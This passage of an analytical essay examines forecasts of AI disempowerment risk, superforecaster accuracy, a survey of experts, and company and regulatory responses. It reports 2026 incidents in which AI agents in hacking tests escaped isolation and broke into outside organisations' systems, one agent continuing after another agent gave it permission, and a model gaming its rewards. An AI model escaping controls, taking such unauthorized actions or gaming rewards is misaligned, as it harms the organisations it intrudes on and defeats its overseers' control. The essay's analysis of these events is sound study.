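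Some replies supported him. One forecaster guessed that 30–60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time. The same forecaster noted that a decision to fund an organisation is also a forecast, yet most people would trust an experienced grantmaker with it over a superforecaster. Chess experts are likewise better than superforecasters at predicting the best move. The forecaster was unsure whether long-term questions about AI were more like chess or geopolitics.

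A former Metaculus employee recalled asking professional forecasters about AI and finding that they were barely aware of the arguments for worrying about it and had little interest in them. The former employee answered the objection that superforecasters might just disagree with those arguments by saying that people who disagree can say what they are rejecting.

The main critic of Larsen's position replied that judging AI risk requires knowledge of regulation, of how technologies spread and of AI itself, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these, so several partly independent judgements may be better than one expert's. The critic agreed that the benchmark forecasts counted against superforecasters but wanted someone to work out by how much. The critic also called Larsen's reasoning partly circular, since he used his own views on AI to decide whose arguments were sound. Larsen accepted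 that he relied on his own views but denied that this was circular, because checking a person's arguments is a legitimate way to decide whether to trust them. He thought the real dispute was over what to compare AI to, and that AI was more like a new species than a normal technology.

This is another dispute over a reference class, which a forecasting record cannot resolve. The benchmark forecasts are most relevant to Timelines, the premise on which Good Judgment's superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith. Underestimating progress is therefore unlikely to be the only reason they gave low answers on the two steps, although their doubts about AGI arriving by 2070 suggest it may be one reason. The tournament results also give no general reason to prefer specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found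 that specialists did no better overall than superforecasters on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Larsen's remark about species suggests that people may disagree about correction because they picture AI differently. Field (2025) found some evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded.

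Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers tended to form two clusters. People who held what Field called the view of AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that talk of catastrophe was overstated and that humans could switch off a misbehaving system. The other view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent and that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control.

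Overall, 35% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which comes close to the correction step. On the scale, where 5 means strong agreement, academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. Those who thought humanity should build AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who thought it should never do so averaged 1.8. Beliefs about control could shape these preferences, but the influence could also run the other way.

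Answers also varied with familiarity with safety research. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed with the statement about switching AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

The survey gives only weak support for that explanation. About 23% of participants knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the 15% of that group who agreed were only three or four people. The averages for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its safety.

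An experiment within the survey could have provided better evidence. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation might have raised concern more, though people learn little about a subject from a few minutes' reading.

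Field measured levels of agreement, not probabilities, and the statement about switching AI off covers any badly behaved system, so someone might agree with it while thinking of a chatbot. To answer Carlsmith's question about Disempowerment, people have to assume that AI systems have already sought power and caused $1 trillion of damage. A person who sees AI as a tool may find that hard to imagine, and may give a low answer because they doubt the assumption rather than because they trust that AI could be switched off. Researchers could check this by asking the same people for a probability and a description of the system they had in mind.

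## How the stated reasons compare with events since 2022

Some of the estimates rest on beliefs about how companies and governments behave, which can be checked before any catastrophe. Optimists expected humans to stay involved in decisions, governments to regulate in response to risk, and developers to hold back after warnings. Pessimists expected competition to push companies to deploy anyway. Most of the relevant evidence dates from 2026, when two leading companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, had left test environments and broken into other organisations' computers.

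No event so far comes near the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. If the 2026 incidents had cost $100 million in total, an illustrative figure, that would be one ten-thousandth of his threshold. These incidents are evidence of how people respond to small warnings, but little evidence of whether people could recover from enormous damage.

### Whether humans stayed in the loop

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that acted without human direction. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Agents that were meant to work separately exchanged messages. One hesitated because it doubted it was allowed to continue, then went ahead when another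 gave it permission.

OpenAI had a chance to intervene earlier. One of its teams noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping them after an alert on 19 July. The company had monitored many of its training runs but not these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

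OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes Claude, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in April. The Office of Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

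Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post acknowledges that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so human review does not guarantee that anyone will act on a warning.

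Both companies have since strengthened supervision, partly by automating more of it. If OpenAI's monitoring raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI wants shutdowns in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic. This automation fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that people would use some AI systems to control others, but it also means people may learn of an important decision only after an automated system has made it.

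These events contradict a broad claim that a human will always approve what AI systems do, but they do not test the narrower claim, common in the tournament, that governments would keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

### Whether warnings made developers hold back

OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", and its response is some of the best evidence for the optimists because the company accepted both a delay and a substantial computing expense. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

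OpenAI also had another reason to pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had decided that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the break-in, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, so the case supports the view that both accidents and promises made in advance can affect what a company does.

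OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release 27 days later, on 3 September, with stronger protections against misuse. An optimist can say that OpenAI used the pause to make the model safer, and a pessimist can say that the warning delayed deployment by only a few weeks. The "Critical" rating measures what a model can do, not whether it seeks power, so the release is not an example of a company knowingly deploying a misaligned system.

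Anthropic also paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of the training had resumed. It had responded to smaller warnings before the incidents became known. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

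Developers therefore respond to warnings, at least when doing so delays them by days or weeks. These cases don't show whether developers would give up a product or a lead over their rivals. OpenAI also quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. That may already count as a "yes" to the question in *Conditional Trees* of whether developers would try to disable a power-seeking system by 2050. The superforecasters gave this a 38% chance and the experts 54%.

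In Carlsmith's terms, the incidents were mostly unintentional deployments, because the models got out during tests. Correction was fairly easy once people noticed, because the companies still controlled the computers running the models. A company would not have that control over a system that had copied itself elsewhere. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it is still hard to reliably identify the most worrying behaviour in tests before release, which makes it more plausible that a developer could deploy a misaligned system by mistake.

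### Whether competition pushed companies on

The clearest evidence that competition weakens caution came before the incidents were known. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for preventing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy had included a promise since 2023 to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

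Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It said that tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed the policy's danger thresholds, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said that some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

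This closely resembles the competitive pressure Carlsmith described. But the decision did not itself put a dangerous system into use, and five months later Anthropic paused some work anyway. OpenAI, which still had a commitment to pause, also resumed much of its work within weeks. Two companies are too few to show how much difference commitments to pause make.

Rivalry may also have affected how the companies described their caution. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that both companies had slowed some work but "neither is stopping". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week the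 company released Astra that it had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", Common Dreams reported.

Competitors can spread caution too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its own within months of the first version, and Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It has also called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. One would expect this from companies that would each prefer a slower race, but a company also gives up little by taking this position while no such arrangement exists.

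### Whether regulation followed risk

Some regulation came before the incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to a July 2026 article by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

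These laws are evidence against the view that governments act only after a disaster, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they do, not to get permission before they train or release a model. A company that must publish a safety policy can still weaken it, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The companies' voluntary policies also served as a foundation for the Californian and New York laws and for the European Union's AI Act.

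The European response shows that even a regulator with legal powers can take months to open an investigation. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Between the disclosure and the Commission's first questions, OpenAI had paused training, resumed some of it and released a more capable model.

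The Commission may also lack authority over these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the models escaped during tests rather than after release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers have disputed how far the Act reaches (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Soares had used risky virus research as an analogy, and Aschenbrenner had used vaccines, which need approval before use. The 2026 incidents look more like the virus research, because the danger arose during development.

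In the United States, the incidents led to proposals but no federal law. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which had not passed by early December. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise. A rival bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a government agency publish voluntary guidelines.

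The optimists were right that politicians would pay attention to AI risk, and some laws now exist. There is less evidence that governments will prevent a dangerous deployment in time. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, no government had imposed a penalty or binding restriction over the incidents, although a small incident gives governments less reason to act quickly than a large one would.

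### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

The tournament also included short-term questions, which allow a more exact check on the forecasters' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI systems' test results, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
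|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. In 2025, an AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

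The main critic of Larsen's argument against deferring to superforecasters wanted an estimate of how much such errors should count. The ratios in the table can be used to make a rough one. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and the full set would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four results depended on the same advances in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The typical ratio for a single question is about three. Someone who began with even odds on which group better understood AI progress would then favour the experts by three to one.

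The experts were not better at predicting technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

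### What those errors imply for the two steps

The 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and climate technology, and AI progress, so accuracy on them does not measure how well someone predicts the response to a dangerous AI system. Someone who can predict a test score from knowledge of computing power, data and training methods may not know enough about profits, laws and rivalries to predict whether a company will delay a product or a regulator will stop it.

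Carlsmith's questions also remove part of the error by requiring forecasters to assume that APS systems are feasible before estimating the chance of deployment or failed correction. A superforecaster who expected APS systems decades too late could still be right about what people would do once they had them.

It is also unclear whether forecasters who underestimated progress should raise or lower their probability of failure. Faster progress leaves regulators and safety researchers less time, which makes failure more likely. But it also produced visible, survivable incidents in 2026 that led companies to improve their safeguards, and such early warnings could make failure less likely.

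The tournament results are little help in choosing between these possibilities. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, so a good score may reflect a habit of expecting little change, which would be a poor guide to a world with APS systems.

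The errors on AI still matter somewhat, more for forecasts of correction than of deployment. Someone who underestimates what AI systems can do may also underestimate how hard it would be to stop one, and the superforecasters' final median of 5% for Disempowerment could partly reflect this. A forecast that a company will release a risky product depends less on how powerful the product is, although people would be more tempted to release a more useful system.

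Scoring forecasts of how institutions respond would give more direct evidence. Before each decision, researchers could have asked forecasters whether OpenAI would release Astra within a month of finding that it might pose a critical risk, or whether the European Commission would open a formal investigation by the end of January 2027. Such questions resolve within months, and enough of them would show who predicts companies and regulators well. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. Its AI questions include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%, and how much US companies will spend on computer research. These questions will again mostly test forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects.
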